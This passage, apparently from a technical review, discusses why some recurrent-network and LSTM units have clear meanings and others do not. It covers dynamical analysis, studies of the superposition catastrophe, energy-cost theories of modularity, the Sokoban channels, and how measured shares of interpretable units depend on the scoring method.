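These networks only had to store a few totals, nine symbols or the sounds of a word. A language model has to track quotations, grammar, topic and spelling at once. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann, 2023) argues that analysis around fixed points becomes intractable when many dimensions of the state fail to settle.

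Setting the input to zero is also more questionable for a language model. *A recurrent neural network without chaos* (2016) reports a test on an LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. With zero input, two states that began almost identical ended up far apart, which is typical of chaos. With real text, the gap between them disappeared and the words controlled the state. *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?* (2020) found no chaos in well-trained LSTMs. When these networks generated text, their states fell into repeating cycles. Whether or not the network is chaotic, we may learn little about what it does while reading from its fixed points at zero input.

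One could instead study the update separately for each kind of input. In the hand-built quotation unit, for example, an ordinary character leaves either of two values almost unchanged, with a time constant of about 3,000 characters, and a quotation mark switches the unit from one value to the other. This fully describes the dynamics of a unit with an obvious meaning. Units that track grammatical number also depend on when their gates open and close. The dynamical view therefore applies to both local and distributed codes, and it explains unclear units only where the movement involves many units at once.

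Recent fixed-point studies have mostly used small tasks. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applies the method to another classification task, sorting users' requests by intent. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) comes closer to text generation, since its networks learn to imitate a random process that produces sequences. It describes both an orbit of the whole state and individual "kick neurons", so the two levels of description can be useful together.

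It is also unclear how general the mechanisms are. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* describes evidence that networks trained on the same task arrive at the same arrangement of fixed points despite very different weights. But *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports networks that solve standard integration and memory tasks without moving along fixed or slow points. Training may therefore usually favour a line attractor without the task requiring one.

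The closest extension to real language modelling uses the Jacobian without fixed points. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, studied Mamba models with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. They calculated how a small change in a layer's recurrent state affects the model's activity at the current and later words, averaged over 1,000 passages of text. Applying this average to a state ranks the words that the state makes more likely. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how high concepts that the model needed as intermediate steps appeared in this ranking.

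In Mamba-2, the recurrent state scored higher than the residual stream on all six types of task. For example, it scored 0.795 against 0.460 on order of operations in arithmetic, and 0.706 against 0.303 on correcting typing errors. On poetry it scored only 0.101. The method defines the content of a state by its effect on what follows, which resembles the dynamical view. However, it uses the same linear map for every context, so its success is equally consistent with meaning lying in static directions.

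### Telling movement from static features

An experiment on an LSTM language model could distinguish the two views. A researcher would take directions found by probes or a sparse autoencoder and push the state slightly along each one in thousands of contexts. If the static view is right, a given push should have about the same effect on the text in every context. If the dynamical view is right, the effect should vary with the state, just as the effect of "good" changes after "not", and the Jacobian at that state should predict the effect much better than an average across states.

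Onion-like codes would be even stronger evidence. To look for them, a researcher would identify information that the LSTM demonstrably uses but linear probes can't find, then try probes that remove one item at a time. Recent characters are a good place to start, because they arrive in order and must share limited space.

Neither result would explain the unclear units by itself. To explain them, the researcher could find the slow directions for ordinary text and try to predict each unit's activity from the state's position along them. If positions along a few dozen directions predicted most units well on new text, those units would be mixtures of quantities that the whole layer tracks. If they predicted only the units that people can already interpret, the rest would need another explanation.

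## Fourth explanation: the task and the data decide whether a unit takes a single meaning

Whether a unit has a clear meaning may depend largely on what the network has to learn, rather than on the internal causes proposed in the explanations so far. The same network might develop units with clear meanings on one task but not on another, depending on how much it has to remember at once and which features occur together in its data. The most direct evidence comes from psychologists who use small recurrent networks as models of human memory.

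### Two pairs of words that look the same

Suppose a network stores words in four units and switches on two of them for each word:

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| sun | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| map | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each word has a unique pattern, so a single word causes no confusion even though some patterns overlap. But if the network holds two words at once by adding their patterns, "cat" and "dog" give a total of 1 in every unit, and so do "sun" and "map". The units then no longer show which pair is in memory, a problem called the superposition catastrophe. Despite its name, it can occur even when there are no more features than units, as in this example with four words and four units. If each word had its own unit, the two pairs would switch on different units.

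A larger vocabulary makes the problem worse. Thirty words form 435 pairs and 300 words form 44,850, so about a hundred times as many pairs have to share the available patterns. A network that has learned which words are likely can still guess, but it will then tend to mistake an unfamiliar word for a familiar one.

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once. The network developed units that each responded to a single letter or a single word, and more of them when more words had to share the same units. When the network had to store only one word at a time, each unit responded to many words, according to the University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014).

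### Letter units in a network that recalls lists

In their follow-up study, Bowers and colleagues examined when such units appear. Their network had 200 hidden sigmoid units, whose activity lies between 0 and 1. Each word combined one of ten opening consonants, one of ten vowels and one of ten closing consonants, giving 1,000 possible words. (Vowels such as "ea" count as one letter here.) The network received up to nine words and then had to output them in order. It had no gates, so all stored information had to pass through the hidden units again at every step.

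Bowers and colleagues trained the network either on single words or on lists, with a vocabulary of either 30 or 300 words. Afterwards they recorded each hidden unit's response to all 1,000 words, one at a time, and scored it for every letter:

```
selectivity = lowest activity for any word with the letter
              − highest activity for any word without it
```

The score ranges from −1 to 1. It is strict, because each letter appears in 100 words and is absent from 900, and a single exception among them can push the score below zero. A positive score therefore implies an AUC of 1. Bowers and colleagues gave a negative score to units that switch off for their letter instead of on.

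| Training | Vocabulary | Recall of new words | Selective units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 30 | 81% | none |
| Single words | 300 | 100% | none |
| Lists | 30 | almost none | none |
| Lists | 300 | nearly as good as for familiar words | 33 at a cutoff of 0.1, 14 at 0.5 |

One of the selective units, for example, separated every word with a "k" from every other word, with a score of 0.73.

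Bowers and colleagues explain the pattern through the superposition catastrophe, in which distributed codes active at the same time form an ambiguous blend. On lists from the small vocabulary, the network can keep distributed codes and resolve the blend in favour of familiar words, so it fails on new ones. The small vocabulary alone can't explain that failure, because a network trained on the same 30 words one at a time could repeat most new words. With 300 words, too many familiar lists fit each blend for this method to work, so the network learns separate units for letters. New words then cause little trouble because they consist of the same letters.

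The letter units might also have come from a harder task or longer training. Training took 15 million trials on lists from the large vocabulary and 3 million on lists from the small one. To test this, Bowers and colleagues made the single-word task harder by shrinking the hidden layer to 100, 50, 25 and finally 10 units. The smallest network needed 10 million trials, but no unit in any of these networks reached a selectivity of 0.5.

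They also repeated all four conditions five times. Letter units again appeared only with lists from the large vocabulary, averaging 23.8 at the lower cutoff and 12.4 at the higher one. The original count of 33 was therefore unusually high, and about 12% of units is a better estimate for this network than 16.5%.

Earlier models of the same kind also followed the pattern. Bowers and colleagues rebuilt two models that could recall new syllables and found letter units in both, but they found none at the 0.5 cutoff in two models that could not recall new items. In one of the successful models, 34 of the 75 hidden units passed the lower cutoff, and in the other, 24 of 200 did. The number of letter units seems to depend more on the number of letters (30 and 26 in these models) than on the size of the layer. If so, widening a layer would lower the share of its units that are interpretable, even if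 every letter kept its own unit.

### The other 167 units

Even in the one condition that produced letter units, most of the units followed no letter by this test. The task probably still required them. Letter units that are either on or off can't show which letters belong together, because the list "kit, bat" contains the same letters as "bit, kat". They also can't store enough information, since specifying six different words in order from a vocabulary of 300 takes about 49 bits and 30 on/off units hold at most 30. The network must therefore have used graded values, the remaining units or both to keep track of the order.

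Bowers and colleagues recorded the units while the network held a single word, so their scores don't show how the letter units behaved when the network held a whole list. A unit that responds cleanly to "k" in one word might have several levels of activity after nine words, depending on where the "k" appeared.

The superposition catastrophe could thus explain why a network has some clear units alongside many unclear ones. The network needs unambiguous units for the parts that many lists share, and it can spread the rest of the information about a list over the other units. Language models have a similar mix, and Karpathy put the interpretable share of their units at about 5%.

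Sparseness hardly differed between the two networks trained on lists. An average word strongly activated 20% of the units in the small-vocabulary network and 14% in the large-vocabulary network. Bowers and colleagues attribute the small drop to the letter units, which are off for most words. Measuring sparseness alone would not have revealed the main difference between the networks.

### What happens without a letter unit

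To find out whether the network needed its 33 letter-selective units, Bowers and colleagues removed each one in turn and tested the network's recall of all 1,000 words, again one at a time. Of these units, 29 switched on for their letter. Removing one of those 29 made the network fail, on average, on 25% of the words with that letter and on almost none of the others.

Removing more selective units did not cause more damage. Averaging the published results gives a failure rate of 16% for the 14 units that passed the higher cutoff and 33% for the 15 less selective ones. Redundancy explains some of this. Eight units could be removed with no damage, including the most selective one (an "i" unit with a score of 0.99), and four of those eight had another unit for the same letter. But the other four were the only selective units for "j", "n", "x" and "z". Bowers and colleagues suggest that the network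 also had a distributed code for "x", which would mean that it stored that letter in two ways.

The four units that switched off for their letter behaved differently. Removing the one for "v" made the network fail on 97% of the words without a "v", and removing the one for "o" made it fail on every word without an "o". Removing either of the other two had little effect. Bowers and colleagues interpret such units as part of a distributed code for every letter but one. A simpler possible explanation is that removing a unit fixes it at zero, which is how these units signal that their letter is present. The network may therefore have failed because it received a false signal for "v" or "o" in words without that letter.

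Many letter units had a role in recall. But Bowers and colleagues reported lesions only for the selective units, so we can't tell from these results whether letter units mattered more than the others.

### Other ways to avoid ambiguity

The superposition catastrophe explains why a network needs separable patterns, but a pattern does not have to be a single unit. Blends of the four words in the first table are ambiguous because two different pairs add up to the same total. A layer of 200 units has room for 30 letter patterns at right angles to one another, each spread over many units, and a weighted sum of the units could then recover each letter in a blend. The rotated code for two features in the first explanation works the same way.

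The shape of the sigmoid may favour letter units. A unit shared by two letters needs different levels of activity for neither, either and both, while a letter unit needs only two levels. A sigmoid unit is least sensitive to small disturbances when it is fully on or fully off. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the letter units, but if it does, they would result partly from the type of unit and not only from the task.

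Gated networks have solved similar tasks without such a code. Csordás and colleagues studied GRUs on a task close to the one that produced letter units, but the smaller GRUs used an onion code instead. The LSTM that Momeni and colleagues trained used a related code. A network that can separate items by scale or rotation has less need for a unit for each item.

Bowers and colleagues accept that distributed codes might solve their task under conditions they did not test. Martin (2021) reports a more direct problem for their explanation in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from the same university. When he increased the potential for the superposition catastrophe, the number of highly selective units did not rise. The effect in the list experiments was large and appeared in every repetition, but it may depend on details of those networks.

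Other tasks can lead a network to develop separate directions while its units stay mixed. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, trained networks to answer several yes/no questions about whether a hidden point lay on one side of a given line, using a series of noisy measurements of the point. If a network gives accurate probabilities, each one reveals the point's distance from a line, because the network is less certain about points close to the line. A few such distances are enough to locate the point.

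Vafidis and colleagues prove that if the questions are varied enough and the measurements are noisy, any network that answers optimally must store an estimate of the point's coordinates. With sigmoid outputs, a linear probe can read the coordinates. With many more questions than coordinates, the directions that represent the coordinates are also nearly at right angles. But the individual units in the trained recurrent networks were "sparse and mixed", so training on the task had produced a separate direction for each coordinate but not a separate unit.

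### Features that leave a reliable mark

The regularity of a feature also affects whether it gets its own unit. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* tested this in networks without recurrence. The networks sorted strings of 500 ones and zeros into ten classes. Every string in a class had the same block of 50 ones and was otherwise random. Usually, 0 to 10% of the hidden units perfectly separated one class from the others.

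When the researchers made the shared block less reliable by replacing some of its ones with zeros, the number of these units fell. It reached zero when about 60% of the block was still ones. The block was still a useful clue at that point, because only a third of the random part was ones. In these networks, a feature got its own unit only when the input signaled it very reliably.

The networks also had far fewer local units when each class had its own output unit than when each class was a pattern over 50 output units. An LSTM language model has a separate output for every character or word it can predict. If the result carries over, its last layer would benefit little from local units for the next character, but it may still need one for something that has no output of its own, such as an open quotation.

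Dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, increased the number of local units, but mainly at extreme settings. The average was 18.4 without dropout, 20.7 when training switched off half the units, and 73.8 when it switched off 90%. At 90%, there were about seven local units per class, so most of the increase came from duplicates. People rarely train with dropout above 50%, so ordinary amounts probably explain little about which units are clear.

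Martin found a similar effect of regularity with images of handwritten digits. He measured a unit's selectivity as the share of a class that activated it above a threshold minus the share of all other images that did, using the best threshold for each unit. Average selectivity was 0.52 for the original images and rose to 0.60 when he added four marked pixels to every image in five of the ten classes, in a different place for each class. Marking all ten classes gave an average of only 0.55, so more regularity did not always mean more selectivity.

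He also mixed the images of eight classes together at random and left the other two intact. About 4,000 of 6,500 units were then most selective for one of the two intact classes, compared with the 1,300 or so expected if units were equally likely to favor any class. Many of these units also responded to other classes.

These results fit the units people have found in LSTMs. A quotation mark, a bracket or the end of a line is always the same character, and it always changes the context in a predictable way. No fixed character signals a sarcastic tone or a change of topic. Strobelt and colleagues gave a similar reason for the clear units in their network trained on chords. But regularity is not enough by itself, because common spelling patterns are regular too, and few of them seem to have their own units.

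### When mixing saves energy

A theory of when features share a unit would ideally start from the features and predict the result. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derived one for networks with two restrictions borrowed from the brain. Activity can't be negative, and the network pays an energy cost for its activity and its weights. Suppose such a network has to store two quantities, s1 and s2. It can mix them in one unit or use two units:

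```
Mixed:      z  = w1 s1 + w2 s2 + b

Separate:   z1 = w1 s1 + b1
            z2 = w2 s2 + b2
```

(A mixed unit can't recover both quantities alone, so the full network combines it with others.) Each bias has to be just large enough to keep its unit from going below zero:

```
b  = −min(w1 s1 + w2 s2)
b1 = −min(w1 s1)
b2 = −min(w2 s2)
```

The energy cost of a unit is its average squared activity. If s1 and s2 have an average of zero and are uncorrelated, the costs are

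```
Mixed:      w1² var(s1) + w2² var(s2) + b²
Separate:   w1² var(s1) + w2² var(s2) + b1² + b2²
```

The variance terms are the same, so mixing is cheaper when

```
b² < b1² + b2²
```

Suppose each quantity can fall as low as −1 and both weights are 1. The separate biases are then 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 2. If both quantities sometimes reach −1 at the same moment, the joint bias has to be 2. Its square is 4, so separate units give the smaller total. If the two are never low together, and their sum never falls below −1.2, the joint bias only has to be 1.2. Its square is 1.44, so mixing gives the smaller total. The two totals are equal when the joint bias is √2, or about 1.41.

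The result depends on which combinations of values are possible, and much less on how common they are. Dorrell and colleagues show that removing a single data point can switch the best code from separate to mixed, if that point is the only one where both quantities are at their lowest. Their full theorem covers any number of quantities and adds a term for correlations between them. For two, separate units are best if

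```
b² + 2 w1 w2 cov(s1, s2) > b1² + b2²
```

for every choice of weights that would mix them, including weights with opposite signs.

When one combination of features never occurs, a network can lower its total penalty by mixing features in a unit. Suppose 20% of the characters in a text are in quotations, 10% are in brackets, and brackets appear only inside quotations. One on/off unit for each feature gives a total penalty of 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. If the network instead uses one unit for quoted text outside brackets and another for text in brackets, the penalty falls to 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, and adding the two units recovers the quotation feature. The first unit mixes the two features, although a person could easily describe what it does. If brackets also appeared outside quotations, this unit would need a bias of 1 to avoid going negative, and using one unit per feature would give the lower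 penalty.

In the theorem, even one character in brackets outside a quotation would make this difference, because the network has to recover both features perfectly. Allowing small errors is more realistic for a language model, and Dorrell and colleagues found that a network allowed such errors ignores very rare combinations.

### Tests in recurrent networks

Dorrell and colleagues tested the idea on linear recurrent networks that had to produce two waves of different frequencies. If one frequency is exactly twice the other, the waves can't both be at −1. When cos(t) is −1, cos(2t) is 1, and their sum never falls below −1.125. The joint bias is therefore well below 1.41, and the theory predicts mixing. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves come arbitrarily close to −1 together, so the joint bias approaches 2 and the theory predicts separate units. The trained networks matched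 both predictions. Networks with ReLU units on a related task also mixed frequencies when one was a multiple of the other, and separated them otherwise.

In a less artificial test, Dorrell and colleagues used one recurrent network to generate data for another. They controlled which combinations of values the first network's tanh units took, and trained the second network, which had ReLU units, to reproduce that activity under the energy cost. The second network's units stayed fairly separate when the values were correlated but all the extreme combinations still occurred. When the researchers removed those combinations, the units became mixed.

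In another experiment, linear recurrent networks tracked their position in a room and their distance and direction from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was always in one of two places. As long as a few rooms had randomly placed rewards, the networks used separate units for position and reward, even though the two were correlated. When every room limited the reward to two places, units responded to both position and reward. Dorrell and colleagues use this result to explain why one research group found rodent neurons that responded only to position, while another found neurons that mixed position with reward.

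In one of their simulations, a network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each of its units followed only one object. To a researcher who knew about only two of the objects, the units for the third seemed to mix the other two. An LSTM unit that seems to respond a little to quotations and a little to short sentences might likewise follow a single feature, such as dialogue, that the researcher hasn't considered.

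### The theorem does not cover LSTMs

An LSTM unit's cell state and hidden state can both be negative, so a mixed unit needs no bias to keep it above zero. Without the bias terms, mixed and separate units incur the same energy penalty. The penalty on weights doesn't force units to separate features either. Dorrell and colleagues prove that it favours directions at right angles, but a rotated code can have those without aligning any feature with a unit. In their experiments with a network that had to report two properties of an image, the hidden units separated the properties only when the researchers both required nonnegative activity and penalised energy use.

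An LSTM's gates can't be negative, but ordinary training doesn't penalise a gate for being open. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict which features share an LSTM unit.

A related argument may still apply through the forget gates. Under the first explanation, two features can share units without harm if the network always keeps or erases them together. Separate units have an advantage if the text ever requires the network to erase one feature and keep the other, as when a bracket closes inside an open quotation. This condition also concerns which combinations of features occur, but it comes from how an LSTM stores information and does not depend on energy.

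To measure how much the missing restrictions matter, a researcher could train two LSTMs on the same text, one of them with non-negative outputs and a penalty on activity, and apply the same test of interpretability to every unit in both. If the restricted network had many more interpretable units and predicted almost as well as the other, much of the difficulty would come from ordinary training rather than the complexity of language.

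### A game player with mostly readable channels

Sokoban is an example of a task that leads a network built from LSTM layers to develop many clear units. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error, with rewards for placing boxes and solving levels.

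The network has three convolutional LSTM layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's state consists of 32 maps of the board, called channels, making 96 in total. Each channel has one value per square. The network applies the same weights at every square, so a channel that marks boxes in one corner will tend to mark them everywhere.

Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand and could label 75 of the 96, or 78%:

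| What the channel represents | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box, in one direction | 20 |
| Future path of the player, in one direction | 10 |
| Paths in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next move, marked at the player's square | 4 |
| Next move, spread over the whole board | 4 |
| Targets, boxes or the player | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

For example, a "box down" channel is active on the squares from which the network will later push a box down, so reading the plan takes little more than looking at where such channels are active.

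The 29 channels that combine several directions are the weakest part of the count. They all concern paths, but they are less specific than channels that follow a single direction. Without them, the labelled share would be 48%. Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to predict each channel's activity from the objects on the board and the moves that followed. The average correlation was 0.66 for box channels and 0.48 for the channels that combine directions, which is not much higher than the 0.40 for channels without a label.

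The researchers tested which channels carry the plan from one step to the next by erasing the channels' stored values and letting the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 non-path channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%. The plan therefore depends mainly on the path channels. But 16 of the 37 non-path channels also have labels, so the test does not compare interpretable channels with uninterpretable ones.

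Taufeeque and colleagues then changed channels according to their labels, to make the player choose a different move. They compared the results with changes along directions that linear probes had found in earlier work:

| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next move, marked at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box channels | 86.3% |
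| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Player channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for player movement | 20.7% |

The player channels did worse than the box channels because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was. They still did much better than the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. Here the individual channels were a better guide to how the network works than a direction fitted to all of them.

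The same structure appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the channels in these networks automatically, requiring an AUC above 0.95 for predicting future moves. They found 28 to 36 channels per network for the movement of boxes or the player, compared with 38 in the original network by the same method. Path channels therefore recur across training runs, but the 78% figure is unconfirmed in the other networks because nobody inspected all their channels by hand.

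### Why Sokoban may favour clear channels

Sokoban requires the network to hold several plans at once, and these can conflict. Two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions, one after the other. A single pattern for that square could easily become ambiguous, much like the blended words. The network stores the directions in different channels, and also uses separate channels for moves within about 10 steps and for later ones. The second box's move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then shifts to a short-term one. We would expect this separation given the superposition catastrophe, although Taufeeque and colleagues did not vary the number of plans to test it.

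The network uses negative values to mark obstacles and abandon bad paths, so clear channels don't require the non-negative activity of Dorrell and colleagues' theory. They don't seem to require an important forget gate either. When the researchers replaced the forget gates with their average values at the start of each move, performance fell by only 2.7%, while doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. The storage argument from the first explanation can't account for clear channels in a network that uses its forget gates so little.

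The result may not apply to ordinary LSTMs. Replacing this network's stored cell values lowered performance by 21%, so most of what it remembers passes through the hidden state. Its output gate is also unusual because it uses tanh, which lets it reverse the sign of what it passes on.

A larger difference is in the channels themselves. In a language model, a unit is one number with its own weights. On a board of 10 by 10 squares, a Sokoban channel is 100 numbers that share their weights, and an observer can view them all at once beside the board they describe. The design ties each number to a known square, which settles much of the channel's meaning in advance, and the observer only has to work out what the number marks there. The hidden state of an LSTM that reads a novel has no such layout.

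Sokoban also has few concepts to represent. Four directions, two kinds of moving object, two time ranges and a handful of object types cover nearly everything on the list of labels, and 96 channels leave room for several copies of each. The copies are useful because the network can pass information only one square at a time within a layer, so channels in different layers help it extend a path faster. A model of English with 512 units has to handle thousands of words, as well as grammar, topic and punctuation. Even if its task favoured a separate unit for every feature, it would have too few units.

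## How the interpretable share is measured and how far it depends on the method

Much of the gap between 78% interpretable channels in the Sokoban network and about 5% interpretable units in Karpathy's language models may come from the tasks, but some of it comes from how the researchers counted. Gale and colleagues found that results varied widely by method when they applied several published measures to 2,239 units in one of the last layers of AlexNet, an image network. On one measure, 1,487 of the units (66%) scored above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, while on another only 14 (0.6%) scored above 0.9. No unit passed the strictest test, which requires a unit to separate one class of images perfectly from all others.

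### What a count has to specify

Any count of interpretable units comes down to this calculation:

```
share = (number of units i with max_k S(i, k) > t) / (number of units examined)
```

S(i, k) is a score for how well unit i follows concept k, and t is a cutoff. A researcher has to choose the units, concepts, score and cutoff, and estimate how many units would pass by chance. Someone who colours text by a unit's activation and looks for patterns makes the same choices without writing them down.

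The measured share depends on whether the test uses an LSTM's cell state (c) or its hidden state (h), since a unit may count as interpretable in one but not the other. Leaving out rarely active units also changes the share. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, analysed only units in a sentence-reading network that were active on at least 5% of their examples.

The list of concepts matters because the formula takes the best match on it. Adding concepts can raise the share but never lower it. So a share based on 30 letters means something different from a share based on 1,200 visual concepts, even if the score and the cutoff are the same.

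### The main scores

The class-mean difference is the measure that put 66% of the AlexNet units above 0.9:

```
D = (μ1 − μ0) / (μ1 + μ0)
```

Here μ1 is a unit's average activity on inputs with the feature, and μ0 is its average on inputs without it. The first section showed that D can give a perfect score to a unit that misses most of the feature. D is also a problem for LSTMs because it assumes that activity is never negative. A unit that averages 0.2 inside quotations and −0.1 outside them would score 3, although the maximum is supposed to be 1.

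AUC, introduced in the first section, depends only on the order of the values, so it also works for units with negative activity. A unit that has consistently lower values when the feature is present has an AUC near 0, so a count of interpretable units should use the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC. This still misses some informative units. If a unit's activity is 0.8 for half of all quoted characters, −0.8 for the other half and 0 everywhere else, its AUC is 0.5, the same as chance.

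Mutual information would give that unit full marks:

```
I(U; F) = H(F) − H(F | U)
```

H(F) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the feature is present, and H(F | U) is the uncertainty that remains once the unit's activity is known. Dividing by H(F) gives a scale from 0 to 1.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used a close relative of this score. They compared a unit's whole distribution of activity for each of k concepts:

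```
JSD = H(mixture of the k distributions) − average of their k entropies
score = √(JSD / log2 k)
```

If the concepts are equally common, JSD equals the mutual information between the unit's activity and the concept. Fereidouni and colleagues argue that averages and on/off thresholds hide useful distinctions, because a unit can be active for several concepts but at a different level for each. On a dataset with 14 categories, the average score was 0.405 for units of the language model Gemma-2-2B and 0.680 for the features of a wide sparse autoencoder. A high score does not guarantee a readable unit, because the unit's exact value could distinguish the categories even if no short description explained what the unit does.

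Mutual information also comes out too high in small samples. If a researcher sorts a unit's activity into B ranges and uses N independent characters, the excess for a yes/no feature is roughly

```
(B − 1) / (2 N ln 2) bits
```

With 20 activation ranges and 1,000 characters, a unit unrelated to the feature would appear to carry about 0.014 bits of information about it. A feature present in 1% of the text has an entropy H(F) of only 0.081 bits, so the unit would seem to supply 17% of the information.

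The last of the common scores is overlap, or intersection over union (IoU):

```
IoU = (inputs where the unit is on and the concept is present)
      / (inputs where the unit is on, the concept is present, or both)
```

Network Dissection, the method behind the rotation tests on image networks, uses this score. It treats a unit as on in the 0.5% of image locations where it is most active and calls it a detector if the IoU is above 0.04. These settings would exclude the hand-built quotation unit. In a novel where 20% of the characters are inside quotations, the unit's top 0.5% would all be quoted characters, but the IoU would be only 0.005/0.20 = 0.025. With these settings, no unit can count as a detector for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the inputs.

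### One unit, several verdicts

A hypothetical unit is on for 90% of the characters in web addresses and 4% of all other characters. Web addresses make up 1% of the text. In 100,000 characters, the unit is on for 900 of the 1,000 in web addresses and 3,960 of the 99,000 others. In the table below, precision is the share of characters with the feature among those the unit is on for.

| Score | Value | Cutoff from the studies | Verdict |
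|---|---|---|---|
| Class-mean difference | 0.91 | 0.9 | pass |
| IoU | 0.18 | 0.04 | pass |
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.95 | fail |
| Precision | 0.19 | 0.75 | fail |
| Smallest gap between the two groups | −1 | 0.1 | fail |
| Mutual information | 44% of H(F) | none | none |

The scores differ because AUC measures how well the unit's activity ranks characters in web addresses above other characters, while precision measures how reliably the unit's activation indicates a web address. The unit ranks them well, but web addresses are so rare that 81% of the characters that activate it lie outside them.

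Gale and colleagues found a real unit of this kind in AlexNet. Unit fc6.1199 looks like a monarch butterfly detector, since 59 of the 60 images that activate it most show a monarch, and its class-mean difference is 0.92. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 butterfly images, and another 72 do not activate the unit at all.

A lower threshold includes far more of the butterfly images. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest informedness, which is the share of butterfly images above the threshold minus the share of other images above it. The unit's informedness was fairly high at 0.82, but about 99% of the images above that threshold showed something other than a butterfly.

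That last figure is a harsh measure because butterflies made up only 0.17% of the images. If a unit responded to every butterfly and just 1% of the other images, 85% of the images it responded to would still not be butterflies. Even so, the example shows why a count of interpretable units should not rely on the strongest activations. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez based their descriptions of LSTM units on five contexts per unit, far fewer than the 60 images that were misleading here.

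### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A description can also fit part of what a unit does. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests scores for this fault by leaving out labels or adding extra ones. A good score should fall in both cases. The same check is easy to work out by hand for a unit that is on for exactly the 1% of characters that lie in web addresses:

| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | As many wrong labels added |
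|---|---|---|---|
| Class-mean difference | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When a feature is rare, AUC does not penalise a description that is too narrow, so a unit that responds to all links could get a near-perfect AUC for "links to images". Precision does not penalise a description that is too broad, and the class-mean difference hardly changes in either case.

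IoU falls in both cases, but it is too generous when both the unit and the concept are common. In the sentence-reading network studied by Mu and Andreas, unit 473 has an IoU of 0.586, the highest among the examples they discuss in the main text, yet they describe its role as unclear. The matching formula requires a noun in the first sentence and rules out "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" in the second, which must be true of most sentence pairs. If a unit and a concept each covered 74% of the examples and had nothing to do with each other, their IoU would be about 0.59. An IoU is therefore hard to judge without the value that chance would give:

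```
chance IoU = pq / (p + q − pq)
```

where p and q are the shares of inputs on which the unit is on and the concept is present.

### Concepts that are missing from the list

Mu and Andreas tried to describe units more fully by combining concepts from a fixed list. Their search starts with single concepts and extends them with AND, OR and NOT, keeping the ten formulas with the highest IoU at each step. They applied it to a layer of 512 units in an image network. For one unit, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A longer formula raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the unit responded to many kinds of sports fields, but not football fields.

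Formulas of up to ten concepts increased the layer's average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099, so even the long formulas left much of the units' activity unexplained. Mu and Andreas read the formulas for a random sample of 128 units and judged that 69% of these units followed a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

Some of the meaningful units would have looked polysemantic if judged only by the dataset's labels. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but the images shared vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. Of the 88 units that Mu and Andreas considered meaningful, 28 followed a visual pattern like this even though the words in their formulas had no obvious connection. LSTM units could easily be misjudged in the same way.

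Mu and Andreas's other network is closer to the subject because it processes text with LSTMs. It takes two sentences and classifies the second as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. However, Mu and Andreas scored units in a later layer, not the LSTM units. Their list contained the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech, for each of the two sentences, and four measures of how many words the sentences shared.

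One unit responded to "nobody" in the second sentence, with an IoU of 0.465. Mu and Andreas tested this description on a new input. The network had correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as following from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When they changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network classified it as a contradiction, although the correct answer was now "neither". Successfully predicting an error like this supports a description better than finding another passage that fits it.

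In this network, the better a formula matched a unit, the less accurate the network's answers were when that unit was on (a correlation of −0.60). In the image network the correlation was positive, at 0.31. Mu and Andreas explain that a list made mostly of words can only match units that follow simple word cues, which are a poor guide to whether one sentence follows from another. The units that passed were the ones the list could describe, and they may not be typical of the rest.

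Longer lists of concepts and longer formulas make it easier for the search to fit chance patterns in the data. About 4,000 concepts form about 8 million pairs, before counting the different ways to combine them. A researcher should therefore choose the formula on one set of examples and score it on another.

### Scores without a list

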